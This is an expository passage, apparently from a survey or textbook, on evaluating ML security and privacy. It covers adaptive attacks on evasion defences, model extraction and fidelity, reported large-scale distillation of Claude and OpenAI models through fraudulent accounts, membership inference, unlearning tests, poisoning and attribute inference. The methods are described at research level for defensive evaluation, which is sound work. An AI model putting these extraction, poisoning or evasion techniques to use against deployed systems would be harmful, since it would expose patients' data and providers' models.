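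A certificate also covers only the kind of change it was written for. Rotating a scan by a few degrees can change many pixels by far more than the budget, though a doctor still sees the same tumour. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro make a similar point about attacks on real objects. Disguised malware has to keep working but doesn't have to look like the original, and a patch on a road sign can be plainly visible. In such cases, the size of the change is a poor measure of what the attacker can do, so the tester has to define the budget by what the attacker must preserve.

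Adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data, can raise robust accuracy, but the *SoK* by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan notes that it also increases membership leakage.

### Testing against attackers who know the defence

Suppose the clinic starts smoothing every scan before the model sees it, and the success rate of an existing attack drops from 60% to 5%. The 5% applies only to attackers who don't know about the smoothing, because the attack was designed for the unprotected model. An attacker who does know can look for changes that survive smoothing, and might succeed on 50% of scans. Cryptographers assume that an enemy knows everything about a system except the secret key. Testers of machine learning models have good reason to be as cautious, because employees leave, vendors publish papers, and attackers can learn a lot about a defence by sending queries.

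Some defences interfere with the attack without making the model harder to fool. Many evasion attacks use the gradient of the loss to decide which pixels to change. A defence that makes this gradient useless will stop these attacks, but the inputs that fool the model still exist, and an attack that doesn't need the gradient may find them. The budget curve can expose this problem. With an unlimited budget, an attacker could replace a tumour scan with a healthy one, so success should reach 100%. If it levels off at 30%, the attack is probably failing for technical reasons. A black-box attack also should not do better than a white-box one, since the white-box attacker could ignore the extra information.

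Defenders have one advantage against poisoning because, as Souly and colleagues observe, the attacker has to commit to the poisoned records first, and the developer can then inspect the data and the trained model. But the attacker may be able to prepare for the inspection. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can run publicly released filters on their own text before posting it. *TraceGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for poisoned image–text data, reports good results on 19 attack configurations but lists adaptive attacks among its limitations. Its results are therefore weaker evidence of how well the filter works against an attacker who has studied it.

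Even an adaptive test shows only how well one group of people could attack a defence with a certain amount of time and computing power, so it can't prove that the defence works. A report should state how much of each they had.

### Copying behaviour and recovering parameters

A rival who wants to take customers from a clinic needs a copy of its model that diagnoses patients well, so accuracy on the task measures the rival's success. Someone planning an evasion attack needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the original, so that input changes which fool the copy are likely to fool the original too. Fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same answer, measures the attacker's success.

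A copied model's accuracy and fidelity can differ considerably. Suppose the original and the copy each diagnose 850 of 1,000 patients correctly. Fidelity is 100% if they give the same wrong answers to the same 150 patients, but 70% if they fail on different patients. Two models built independently with 85% accuracy would agree on at least 72% of patients if their errors were unrelated, so a fidelity of 75% would be no evidence of theft. The tester should compare the copy's fidelity with that of a model the attacker could have built without any queries. Fidelity also depends on the test inputs, because two models can agree on nearly all routine cases and disagree on rare ones.

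Recovering the parameters is a stricter goal, and the tester measures how far the recovered values are from the real ones. Swapping two neurons in a neural network, along with their connections, reorders the parameters without changing the model's behaviour, so the tester has to match up the neurons before comparing.

Query cost is the number of queries, or the amount of money, that an attacker needs to reach a given fidelity or parameter error. It depends on how much information each answer reveals. A logistic regression model with 20 inputs has 21 parameters. If the service returns exact probabilities, each answer provides one equation, and 21 suitable answers can determine all the parameters. If the service returns only the predicted label, such as a diagnosis, each answer reveals much less, and the attacker needs far more answers to build even an approximate copy. A large neural network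 has too many parameters for this calculation to be practical, so copying its behaviour is usually a more realistic goal.

### Reported distillation of commercial models

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller versions, but a competitor can distill them too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a provider that checks accounts one at a time could easily miss the total. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models.

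In a joint advisory on distillation in September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named six companies and said they had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. In the same month, Anthropic attributed a single campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report.

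These query costs may be too low. The agencies say the companies spread their requests over several providers and routes, so no single provider sees all of them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that buying other people's conversations with a model is harder to stop than direct querying. These conversations would look like ordinary use in the provider's records.

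The larger gap is that the published figures give the number of exchanges but not what the companies gained from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the figures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector. Measuring the gain would require training the same model with and without the other company's outputs and comparing the results at several query counts. Only the accused companies are well placed to do this. Counting exchanges also doesn't settle which of them were illegitimate, and Fortune (2026) raises the question of where industry standard practice begins.

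### How this differs from measuring privacy

A membership audit can test randomly chosen patients and report how often the attack is right, but an evasion attacker may be able to choose which scan to submit. If 999 of 1,000 scans resist every allowed change, robust accuracy is 99.9%, yet an attacker who can submit any of them will succeed with the remaining one. The 99.9% figure is useful only if the attacker has to use a given patient's scan.

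Bob usually can't check whether a flag is correct, but an evasion attacker often sees the model's answer and can try again after a failure. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. The attacker's budget should therefore include the number of attempts, unless the service locks the attacker out after a few failures.

Privacy attackers also adapt, but a differential privacy guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. A certified radius covers such attacks only for one kind of change to the input. The clinic also can't learn from its test data how often anyone will attack. A success rate of 5% is the chance that an attempt works, whether the clinic faces one attempt in ten years or one every hour.

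## How risk changes from data preparation to deletion

The result of a leakage test applies to the version of the model tested, and may no longer hold if the clinic corrects its labels, switches to a pretrained model or deletes a patient's record. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* measured the effect of such changes by altering one part of the process at a time. Its baseline is ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained from scratch on CIFAR-100.

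The attack that did best overall is the simple method that sets a separate threshold for each class. The number it compares with the threshold is the modified entropy. With *p_y* as the probability of the correct label and *p_i* as the probability of each other label,

modified entropy = −(1 − *p_y*) × ln *p_y* − Σ *p_i* × ln(1 − *p_i*)

Suppose the clinic's model chooses between three diagnoses. If it assigns a probability of 98% to the right diagnosis and 1% to each of the others, the result is about 0.0006. If it assigns 98% to a wrong diagnosis and 1% to the right one, the result is about 8.4. The attack flags a record when this number is below the threshold for its class.

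In the study's audit mode, the tester tunes the thresholds with the target model's membership labels. In attack mode, the attacker has only similar data, trains five shadow models on it, and uses the thresholds that work on those models. Without the membership labels, the modified-entropy attack is about 2 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-100 and 7 points less accurate on a 100-class set of ImageNet photographs.

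| Target model | Modified entropy | Quantile attack | LiRA | Flagging every correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, baseline | 82% | 81% | 74% | 69% |
| ResNet-18, 10% of labels wrong | 87% | 78% | 79% | 75% |
| ResNet-18, DP-SGD | 70% | 70% | 52% | 64% |
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 82% | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained and fine-tuned | 58% | 73% | 60% | 59% |

*Balanced accuracy on CIFAR-100 in audit mode, where guessing gives 50%. The last column is a calculation from each model's training and test accuracy.*

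The quantile attack uses known non-members to predict how the target model would score on each record if it had not trained on that record, and flags records on which the model scores better than predicted. This accounts for each record's difficulty without shadow models.

### Wrong labels, noise and fine-tuning

Giving 10% of the training images wrong labels raised the modified-entropy attack's accuracy from 82% to 87%. Even if the attack became right about every mislabelled image, that would account for less than 2 points of the rise. The rest must come from correctly labelled images, probably because the model became worse at classifying new images. Its test accuracy fell from 62% to 49%, while its training accuracy stayed near 100%.

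The effect nearly disappears at a strict threshold. At an FPR of 0.1%, the same attack found 8.9% of members before the labels were corrupted and 9.2% afterwards, while RMIA found fewer members after the corruption. Labelling errors might therefore raise the clinic's average leakage without helping Bob, who needs to be sure about one person.

Training with DP-SGD lowered the attack's accuracy to 70%, or 68% in another table of the study. The study doesn't report ε, so readers can't tie this result to a particular privacy guarantee. The noise was probably weak, because the DP-SGD model still classified 96% of its training images correctly and did better than the baseline on new images.

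The error rates allow a rough estimate of ε. At the threshold where the attack missed 0.1% of members, it correctly identified 27% of non-members. Differential privacy limits the second rate to about e^ε times the first, so ε would have to be at least ln(270), or about 5.6. The testers tuned the thresholds on the same records, which inflates the estimate somewhat.

Fine-tuning seems to help most because it cut the modified-entropy attack's accuracy from 82% to 58%, but the quantile attack still reached 73% against the fine-tuned model. Flagging every correctly classified image as training data would have reached 59%, so the 58% reflects the weakness of the modified-entropy attack more than the privacy of the model. The result also covers only the images used for fine-tuning, and the pretraining images could leak separately.

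Risk also depends on the stage of training. The attacks the researchers tracked became more accurate as training went on, and the gap between training and test accuracy grew from 23 to 37 percentage points between the 100th and 110th pass through the data. A clinic that tested its model at the 100th pass could badly underestimate how much the final version leaks.

### Why simple attacks beat LiRA in this study

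On the baseline, modified entropy beat LiRA by 8 points in audit mode and 13 in attack mode, so access to the membership labels doesn't explain the ranking. LiRA probably did worse because the researchers used only five shadow models. They also trained these models on separate data, so none had seen the records under test.

The last column of the table supports this explanation. In attack mode, LiRA was right about the baseline model 67% of the time, slightly less often than the rule that flags every correct answer. Against the DP-SGD model, LiRA scored 52%, while the rule would have scored 64%. The study concludes that LiRA adapts poorly to the noise in DP-SGD. An attack that does worse than such a crude rule probably had too few shadow models to work properly, so its low score is not evidence that the model is protected.

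The ranking of attacks also depends on the measure. On CIFAR-10, modified entropy was right 66% of the time and LiRA less than 60%, but at an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA found 1.4% of members and modified entropy only 0.4%. A copyright holder who wants to find every work used in training, however, would rather check some false alarms than miss a work. For such users, the study reports the share of non-members that an attack correctly rules out while missing only 0.1% of members. On the baseline, this share was 61% for modified entropy, 48% for RMIA and 2% for LiRA.

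All of these models except the fine-tuned one overfitted heavily. Jebreel and Sánchez found much less leakage in better-trained models, so the absolute figures may not apply to a carefully built service.

### What an update reveals

If the clinic updates its model every night, an attacker can save one version's answers and compare them with the next version's. For a simple example, suppose the clinic publishes the average age of its 10,000 patients as 50.000 years, then adds Alice and publishes 50.003. Neither average alone reveals much about her, but together they show that she is about 80: 10,001 × 50.003 − 10,000 × 50.000 ≈ 80.

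In *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022) found the same effect in trained models. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures of clothing and updated it with ten more. An attacker who saw only the updated model could tell the new pictures from unused ones 52% of the time. Comparing each picture's loss before and after the update raised this to 79%. When the update contained 320 new pictures, the same comparison was right 70% of the time.

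An attacker can also work out when a record was added. After eight updates to a CIFAR-10 model, Jagielski and colleagues were right 38% of the time about both whether an image was used and in which update, compared with 6% for guessing. Retraining on the whole dataset leaked less than training on the new records alone when updates were small, but often leaked more when they were large, so the clinic would have to test both methods.

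Recent work targets the whole series of model versions. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* reports that auditors can get tighter results by choosing when to insert a record as well as which one. *Timing is Everything* (2026) describes an attack that follows a record's confidence scores across versions and predicts when the record entered the training data and when it left. If a clinic trained the model, those dates could show when Alice was a patient and when she asked the clinic to delete her data.

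### What a deletion reveals

Deleting a record changes the model, and that change can reveal information about the record. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) showed that comparing the models before and after a deletion often exposes the deleted record better than an ordinary membership attack, especially when the model generalises well. Retraining from scratch removes the record's influence from the new model, but someone who kept the old parameters can still compare the two. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reconstructs deleted records from the parameters of simple models before and after full retraining.

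Deleting some patients' records may also leave the remaining patients more exposed. The experiments that removed the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 images showed this for individual records. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) examined the retained records as a group. On CIFAR-10, an attack correctly flagged 80% of them before the deletion and 91% after full retraining without the deleted records. These figures leave out false alarms, and an attack that flagged every record would score 100%, so the increase doesn't prove that the attack improved.

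Their other experiments are more informative. They built an attack that sorts records into retained, deleted and never used, based on the probability that each model gives the correct label:

- A retained record tends to have a high probability in both models.
- A deleted record tends to start high and then drop.
- A record that neither model used tends to be lower in both.

The sum and difference of the two probabilities therefore separate the groups. At best, the attack sorted 95.6% of records correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. It sorted only 37.5% correctly on CIFAR-10 models that overfitted little both before and after the deletion. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) also reports that access to both models makes retained records easier to identify.

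Saving up deletion requests and processing them together may not help. Fu and colleagues found that their attack became more accurate as the share of deleted records grew, although it still worked when only 0.1% of the data was removed. Training both models with differential privacy at ε = 5 reduced the attack to near guessing but lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68% to 50%.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

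One approximate alternative to retraining is to raise the model's loss on the deleted records while training it further on the rest. A tester then runs a membership attack to try to tell the deleted records from records the model never used. The unlearning method passes the test if the attack does no better than chance.

In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that passing a test can be weak evidence that unlearning worked. They trained 256 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and made 40 copies of each, unlearning 200 images in every copy. A common test, which applies one rule to all images, was right 78% of the time before unlearning and less than 55% of the time after the two best methods.

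The researchers then used U-LiRA, a version of LiRA that tests each image separately. It compares 128 shadow models that never trained on the image with 128 that trained on it and then unlearned it. Against the same two methods, its advantage over guessing was two to three times as large.

A single rule for all patients can miss errors that cancel out. In the LiRA example, models trained without Alice gave her an average score of 2, and models trained without Carol gave her an average of 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose unlearning leaves Alice at 1 and Carol at 7. Their combined average is still 4, so comparing averages would not reveal a problem. Testing each patient separately would show that both scores are off by one standard deviation.

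Too much unlearning can also make removed examples easier to detect. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 language model on invented examples and then tried to remove them. The U-LiRA attack's accuracy on random strings was lowest after two passes of unlearning. By the tenth pass, it had returned to its level before unlearning, because the model's loss on the strings had become unusually high. For invented personal information and false statements, the attack's accuracy never fell below 80%.

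Testing randomly chosen records also makes unlearning look better than it is. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared random CIFAR-10 images with highly memorised ones, which were deleted together with well-protected images. At an FPR of 1%, the paper's attack identified 3% of the random images and 8.5% of the memorised ones after unlearning with SCRUB, and 7% and 23% after unlearning with a method that raises the loss. The difference for SCRUB is uncertain because each group had only about 200 deleted images, so an FPR of 1% means about two false alarms.

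In the tests on memorised images, one method leaked far more than the other. A tester who compared only accuracy would have missed this, because both methods' accuracy on the deleted records was about equally far from a retrained model's.

Before relying on an attack, the clinic can check whether the attack detects records that have definitely not been deleted. The full-pipeline study did a similar check by testing whether attacks could tell an original model from one retrained without 5% of its data. The best attack was right 88% of the time and LiRA 64%. The attack by Jayaraman and colleagues, which adds noise to a record, was right 50% of the time. Every unlearning method would pass a test that used this attack, including one that did nothing. The study also compared two real unlearning methods, and which one came closer to retraining depended on the attack.

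### When a defence or an attack changes another risk

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences against evasion, including adversarial training, and found that all six increased membership leakage. Compared with undefended models, the attacker's advantage was up to 4.5 times as large on a set of face images, 3.5 times on CIFAR-10 and twice on pictures of clothing.

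These defences train the model to give the same answer for every small change to a training record. Each record therefore affects the model's answers in the region around it, and this stability carries over only partly to new records. One robust CIFAR-10 model classified 99% of its training images and 87% of new ones correctly, while the figures for an undefended model were 100% and 95%. The accuracy gap alone would give an attacker an advantage of 0.12 against the robust model and 0.05 against the undefended one.

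The 2019 figures are averages, so they don't show how much the most exposed records were affected. *DeMem* (2024), which aims to reduce memorisation in adversarially trained models, instead measures leakage with LiRA at a low false positive rate. The clinic would need to run a similar test on its own model, because a multiple from 2019 can't be applied to a different defence and dataset.

Poisoning can expose other people's records too. *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022) added 1,000 aeroplane photographs with random wrong labels to 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The AUC of a membership attack on the clean aeroplane images rose from 0.69 to 0.93. Because the classes were balanced, about half of the aeroplane pictures in the training set had wrong labels. A model could no longer fit the data by learning what aeroplanes look like, so it had to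 memorise individual pictures.

That is a large budget for an attacker, and anyone who inspected the labels would notice the attack. Chen and colleagues also designed a correctly labeled version of the attack for models built on a public pretrained network. Each poisoned picture looks normal to a person, but the network represents it like a picture from the targeted class. *Truth Serum* (2022) extended poisoning-based privacy attacks to attribute inference and to extracting text from language models.

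The 2026 label-noise experiment shows that careless labelling can raise average leakage even without an attacker, though much less than targeted poisoning did. Differential privacy limits the damage from poisoning because its guarantee covers every dataset, including poisoned ones. A membership test that the clinic ran before the poisoning provides no such guarantee.

### Several attacks on one model

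If one attack reveals that 5% of the clinic's patients were members, and another recovers the HIV status of 5%, then between 5% and 10% of patients are exposed in at least one way, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The *SoK* conjectures that overfitting and memorisation explain why a defence against one risk changes others. If they also make the same unusual records vulnerable to several attacks, the overlap will be large. The success rate of an evasion attack doesn't belong in this total, because it counts scans that an attacker can alter rather than patients whose data leak.

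Separate tests may measure different models. If the clinic measures leakage, adds adversarial training and then measures robust accuracy, both results may be reassuring, but only the robust accuracy applies to the model it puts online.

Running several attacks on the same model avoids this problem. ML-Doctor, a tool from 2022, combines membership inference, model theft and model inversion, which reconstructs inputs from what a model reveals. According to the full-pipeline study, work with ML-Doctor showed that dataset complexity and the degree of overfitting strongly affect how well attacks succeed. The study's own toolkit covers only membership inference but compares 14 variants of it.

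For deletions, the method by Naderloui and colleagues uses one set of shadow models to measure leakage from the original model, traces of deleted records, exposure of retained records, and how closely the resulting model matches a retrained one. By comparing results like these, the clinic can see when a change improves one measure but worsens another.

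## Whether membership inference is a real privacy threat

Most of the tests so far count a successful membership attack as a privacy failure. According to Strobel and Shokri, NIST and the UK's data protection regulator also treat membership inference as a breach of confidentiality. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, argue that the threat is weak under realistic conditions. Their argument has five steps:

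1. An inference threatens privacy only if it reveals something new and sensitive about a person with near certainty.
2. Membership can do this only if the training data cover a whole population, and then everybody already knows who the members are.
3. Companies deploy models that generalise well and compete with the best available, so success against worse models is poor evidence about real services.
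4. No published attack identifies members of such models reliably and at a reasonable cost.
5. Defences such as differential privacy (DP) therefore cost more accuracy than the threat justifies, and regulators could consider relaxing their requirements.

The argument covers models that classify or predict. Jebreel and colleagues leave generative models for later work because researchers have already shown that such models memorise and leak training data.

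They turn the steps into five conditions and say a real threat must meet all of them. They then check 13 well-known attacks and the datasets researchers had tested them on, 61 pairs in total.

| Condition | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for sensitive disclosure | The data cover a whole population; nobody else matches what the attacker knows but has a different confidential value; the attacker's knowledge is plausible | No dataset covers its population |
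| Model not overfitted | Training and test accuracy differ by at most 10 percentage points | 10 of the 37 pairs with enough information |
| Competitive model | Test accuracy is within 5% of the best published figure | 12 of the 50 pairs with enough information |
| Reliable inference | FPR near zero; precision of at least 95% at a prior of 10% | 16 of 61 pairs |
| Feasible cost | At most one extra model, a fairly simple decision rule and a moderate number of queries | 5 of 13 attacks |

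Only seven of the 37 pairs whose overfitting could be judged used models that were both competitive and not overfitted. No attack met all of the last four conditions on any dataset.

### The membership paradox

The first condition is based on what Jebreel and colleagues call the membership paradox. Suppose an attacker knows Alice's age, postcode and a few test results, and wants to use membership to learn her diagnosis. If the data cover only part of the population, the record the attack detects might belong to somebody else with the same details, so Alice can plausibly deny that the diagnosis is hers. If the data cover everybody, she can't deny it, but the attacker already knew that she was a member. They argue that a membership attack therefore adds little in either case, however well it works.

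A membership inference attack that identifies a patient's record as training data might instead be detecting a similar patient's record. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* offers some evidence for this, citing earlier work in which non-members close to a training record often got member-like predictions.

Her deniability shrinks as the attacker learns more about her, because few people share the same 50 lab results. Jebreel and colleagues reply that assuming so much knowledge makes an attack contrived. Their objection is fair when the attacker is a stranger, but less so when it is an insurer, a partner hospital or an employer like Bob, who has an applicant's health details. Some attackers may not need the exact record. The *SoK* on privacy games describes subject-level inference, in which an attacker infers that a person's data were used in training while knowing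 only what that person's data generally look like. For example, the attacker might have other photographs of Alice but not the ones used in training.

The paradox also depends on what "population" means. For a hepatitis dataset in their survey, Jebreel and colleagues take the population to be hepatitis patients. If the data covered all such patients, Alice's membership would be obvious to anyone who knew she had hepatitis. Bob doesn't know she has it, so he would learn it from her membership, and she couldn't deny it because the data would cover every patient.

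Jebreel and colleagues grant that membership itself can be the secret, for example when the data come from an addiction programme. But their first condition still requires the data to cover a whole population, and they argue that such coverage makes membership trivial. No useful membership attack could meet this condition, so it can't separate harmful attacks from harmless ones.

### Three datasets

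Suppose an addiction clinic has trained a model on its patients, and an employer has details of 10,000 job applicants, 200 of whom were patients there. An attack with a TPR of 2% and an FPR of 0.1% flags four patients and about ten other people. The chance that a flagged applicant was a patient is 29%, up from 2% before the attack.

This attack falls far short of the required 95% precision, and everyone it flags can plausibly deny having been a patient. But an employer choosing between two similar applicants may still reject the flagged one. The attack can also harm the ten people it flags who never had treatment, through the same false alarms that Jebreel and colleagues count as a sign that an attack is weak. They accept that uncertain inferences can provide leads for further investigation, but argue that these leads still leave people with plausible deniability.

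US rules protect this kind of membership. Under *Confidentiality restrictions and safeguards* in the eCFR, the online federal code, a facility publicly known only as an addiction clinic needs written consent or a court order to acknowledge that a named person is there. This applies even if the person asking already knows, and a refusal to answer must not reveal that the named person is being treated. The rules don't mention trained models, so how they apply to a model's predictions is a separate legal question.

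The paradox is clearest for a national register of all residents, where membership is as uninformative as on the island where everyone is a patient. A model trained on the register could still leak Alice's diagnosis. An auditor's membership test would then be useful for measuring how strongly her record affects the model, even though revealing her membership is harmless.

Suppose a study enrols 40 of a country's 200 patients with a rare disease. An attacker who knows that Alice has the disease would learn only that she took part. One who has her test results but not her diagnosis could learn that she has the disease, but would struggle to be sure. If the country has 10 million people and the attack is run on all of them, even one that finds all 40 participants with a false positive rate of 0.001% would also flag about 100 other people. The attacker would first have to narrow the list of candidates,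 for example to patients of one specialist.

By the paradox, Alice should be able to plausibly deny having taken part in the study, because it covers only a fifth of the patients. But that wouldn't help her deny the diagnosis if the people whose records resemble hers are the other 160 patients, who have the same disease.

When a genetic study pools DNA from people with a disease, learning that someone is in the pool reveals that they have the disease, even if the study includes only a small share of all patients. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) lists Homer and colleagues' DNA test for such membership among the well-known breaches of privacy.

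### Suspicion and proof

Deniability matters more when somebody has to prove a claim. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, studied how a model's owner could deny having used a particular record:

1. The owner keeps a log of every training step, including the batch of records used and the resulting parameters.
2. For each batch that contained Alice's record, the owner searches for a batch without it that would have changed the parameters in almost the same way.
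3. The owner puts the substitute batches in the log.
4. A third party reruns the steps in the log and finds that they lead to nearly the same parameters.

Kong and colleagues produced valid forged logs for at least 98.8% of the training records in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. Such a log shows that the owner could have reached the same model without Alice's record, but doesn't prove that the owner left it out. That would be enough to raise doubt in court, but Bob can reject Alice's application without first convincing a court.

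The method also fails for outliers, which are often the most exposed records. Kong and colleagues add that their results do not apply to internal audits, in which the owner runs the attack to measure leakage.

Membership inference is also weak evidence that a company trained on someone's data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone making that claim would have to show that the attack rarely flags data the model didn't use. That would require comparable models trained without the data, which an outsider can't produce for a large model. The paper recommends inserting canaries or watermarks into the data before publishing it, or extracting the text itself from the model. Even an attack that is useless as evidence in a lawsuit can influence a hiring decision.

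### How much the 61 tests show

The seven tests on competitive models that did not overfit all used easy datasets, namely census records, handwritten digits and a small set of breast cancer samples. One attack on the digits found a single member of the training set and met all of the last four conditions except the one on the attacker's resources, because it needed 50 extra models.

Some of the thresholds favour the attacks. Jebreel and colleagues count an attack as reliable at any prior if its measured precision was 100%. As with the clinic's test on 100 non-members, zero false positives doesn't prove the true rate is near zero. In the hepatitis data, one of these perfect scores came from a single correctly identified patient. The true number of reliable pairs may therefore be lower than 16.

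Other thresholds disfavor the attacks. The best published accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.5%, so a model needs at least 94.5% to count as competitive. RMIA had a measured precision of 100% against a model with 92.4% accuracy and a gap of 7.5 points between training and test accuracy. This result fails the competitiveness condition, although a clinic with 10,000 scans might well deploy a model that far behind the best. It also fails the cost condition, which mainly counts extra models instead of computing time or money, so 50 small digit classifiers count as more expensive than one huge network. An attacker can also reuse the same extra models against many people.

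Most of these experiments compared attacks with one another, so the researchers had little reason to build the best possible target model. The survey shows that nobody in this literature has demonstrated a reliable attack that needs few resources and works on a strong model, but not that such an attack is impossible. The LiRA re-evaluation by Jebreel and Sánchez is better evidence because it used well-trained models and found that an outside attacker's precision often fell well below 95%.

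Even so, the overfitting condition uses average accuracy, which can hide a few exposed records. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that some records remain vulnerable in models that generalise well. They respond that attacks flag different records when the training varies slightly, which reduces confidence in any single flag. This should make Bob less certain, but it doesn't protect patients whose records leak from the deployed model.

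Published attacks also set only a lower limit on what attackers can do. Wang and colleagues combined four attacks and found many members that the best single attack missed. Jebreel and colleagues accept that their conclusion about regulation holds only until somebody develops better attacks.

### Why a limit on membership inference limits other attacks

Jebreel and colleagues would prefer to measure re-identification, attribute disclosure and reconstruction directly. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, proved that one limit covers all of these attacks on a single record. Suppose an attacker knows every record except Alice's and could guess her diagnosis with probability *b* without the model. Then

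chance of success with the model ≤ highest possible TPR of a membership attack with an FPR of *b*

Anyone who could recover her diagnosis from the model could also test whether her record was in the training data. They would run the recovery attack and answer "member" if the result matched her real diagnosis. If the model had been trained without her record, the result would match with probability at most *b*, so the test's false positive rate is at most *b*. The recovery attack therefore can't succeed more often than the true positive rate of the best membership attack with that false positive rate.

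With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who could guess the diagnosis 0.1% of the time without the model could guess it at most 0.27% of the time with the model.

The limit comes from the differential privacy proof, and a failed LiRA attack doesn't establish it. The limit also works in only one direction, because a model can reveal membership without revealing anything else. A high membership score can therefore overstate the danger of reconstruction, as Jebreel and colleagues argue.

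The same work weakens their objection that differential privacy reduces accuracy too much. Part of the accuracy loss came from loose conversions between ε and the success of actual attacks. For the state-level data from the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6, a standard analysis gave a limit of more than 99 percentage points on how much attribute inference could improve, while Kulynych and colleagues proved a limit of 52. Their method needs about 20% less noise for the same level of risk, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70% in one text classification test. The accuracy loss can still be large, especially for small datasets, but a clinic can choose the amount of noise based on the attacks it wants to prevent.

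### The smoker who never joined the study

Dwork gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. The finding harms her, though it may also persuade her to stop smoking. Her premiums would have risen whether or not her data were in the study, so the harm doesn't come from a leak of her record. Differential privacy is designed to limit the harm that comes from taking part while leaving findings like this one intact.

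Researchers have confused statistical inference with privacy violations. Kenny and colleagues used census statistics to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with differentially private statistics as without, and Kenny's team concluded that differential privacy might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, answered that differential privacy should work this way. The predictions used general relationships between names, places and ethnicity, and a voter who moved across the country could get a different prediction.

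Jebreel and colleagues define a threat as a large change in what the attacker believes about somebody, which creates a related problem. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that comparing beliefs before and after a release counts even the finding that smoking causes cancer as a privacy violation. The game Strobel and Shokri describe avoids this problem because it compares models trained with and without Alice's record.

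### Attribute inference against imputation

Statisticians often fill in missing values from known ones, which is called imputation. If a survey record lacks a person's sex but gives the job as construction worker, "male" is a good guess. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) uses this example to explain why accuracy alone can't demonstrate leakage. If 98% of construction workers are men, an attack that correctly infers the sex of 98% of them reveals nothing about any individual.

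Whether a model appears to leak private data can depend on what an attack's results are compared with. In 2014, researchers reported that a model for setting doses of the drug warfarin leaked patients' attributes. Their attack was 22% more precise than guessing from how common each value was. According to Francis and Wagner, the improvement over the same attack on patients outside the training data was only 3%.

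Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested how much a model adds to what an attacker could guess without it. They trained models on Texas hospital records and tried to identify Hispanic patients, who made up 28% of the data. The black-box attacker entered each possible ethnicity and checked how confident the model was in the patient's known outcome. The white-box attacker looked inside the model for the neurons whose activity best tracked the ethnicity. In the versions shown here, both attackers also used imputation.

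| Similar records the attacker has | Imputation alone | With black-box access | With white-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

*Share of the attacker's 100 most confident guesses that were right.*

Access to the model barely helped an attacker who already had 5,000 similar records, but white-box access doubled the share of correct guesses when the attacker had only 50. In the second case, the attacker was learning from the model what similar patients were like, which 50 records were too few to show.

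Two further tests suggest that the attack didn't depend on individual training records. Jayaraman and Evans identified about 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation missed but the white-box attack found. When they removed these patients from the training data and retrained the model, about 23 were still exposed. They also trained a model with differential privacy at ε = 1. Using only this model, the white-box attack was correct on about 49% of its top guesses for members and 48% for non-members.

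Measuring attribute disclosure instead of membership, as some advise, would also overstate leakage without a comparison to imputation. Inferences from general patterns can still harm people, and as Jayaraman and Evans point out, the person harmed doesn't care whether the attacker learned something from those patterns or from their record. The remedies differ, however. A patient can prevent leakage by staying out of the training data, but only the clinic can prevent inferences from general patterns, by limiting what the model reveals or who can use it.

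Averages can also hide the risk to a small share of people. The US Census Bureau once argued that its 2010 data exposed people's race and ethnicity, but Francis showed that guessing the majority group in each block predicted them even better. The Bureau then looked only at people outside their block's majority and found that an attacker could identify race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population, or about 900,000 people.

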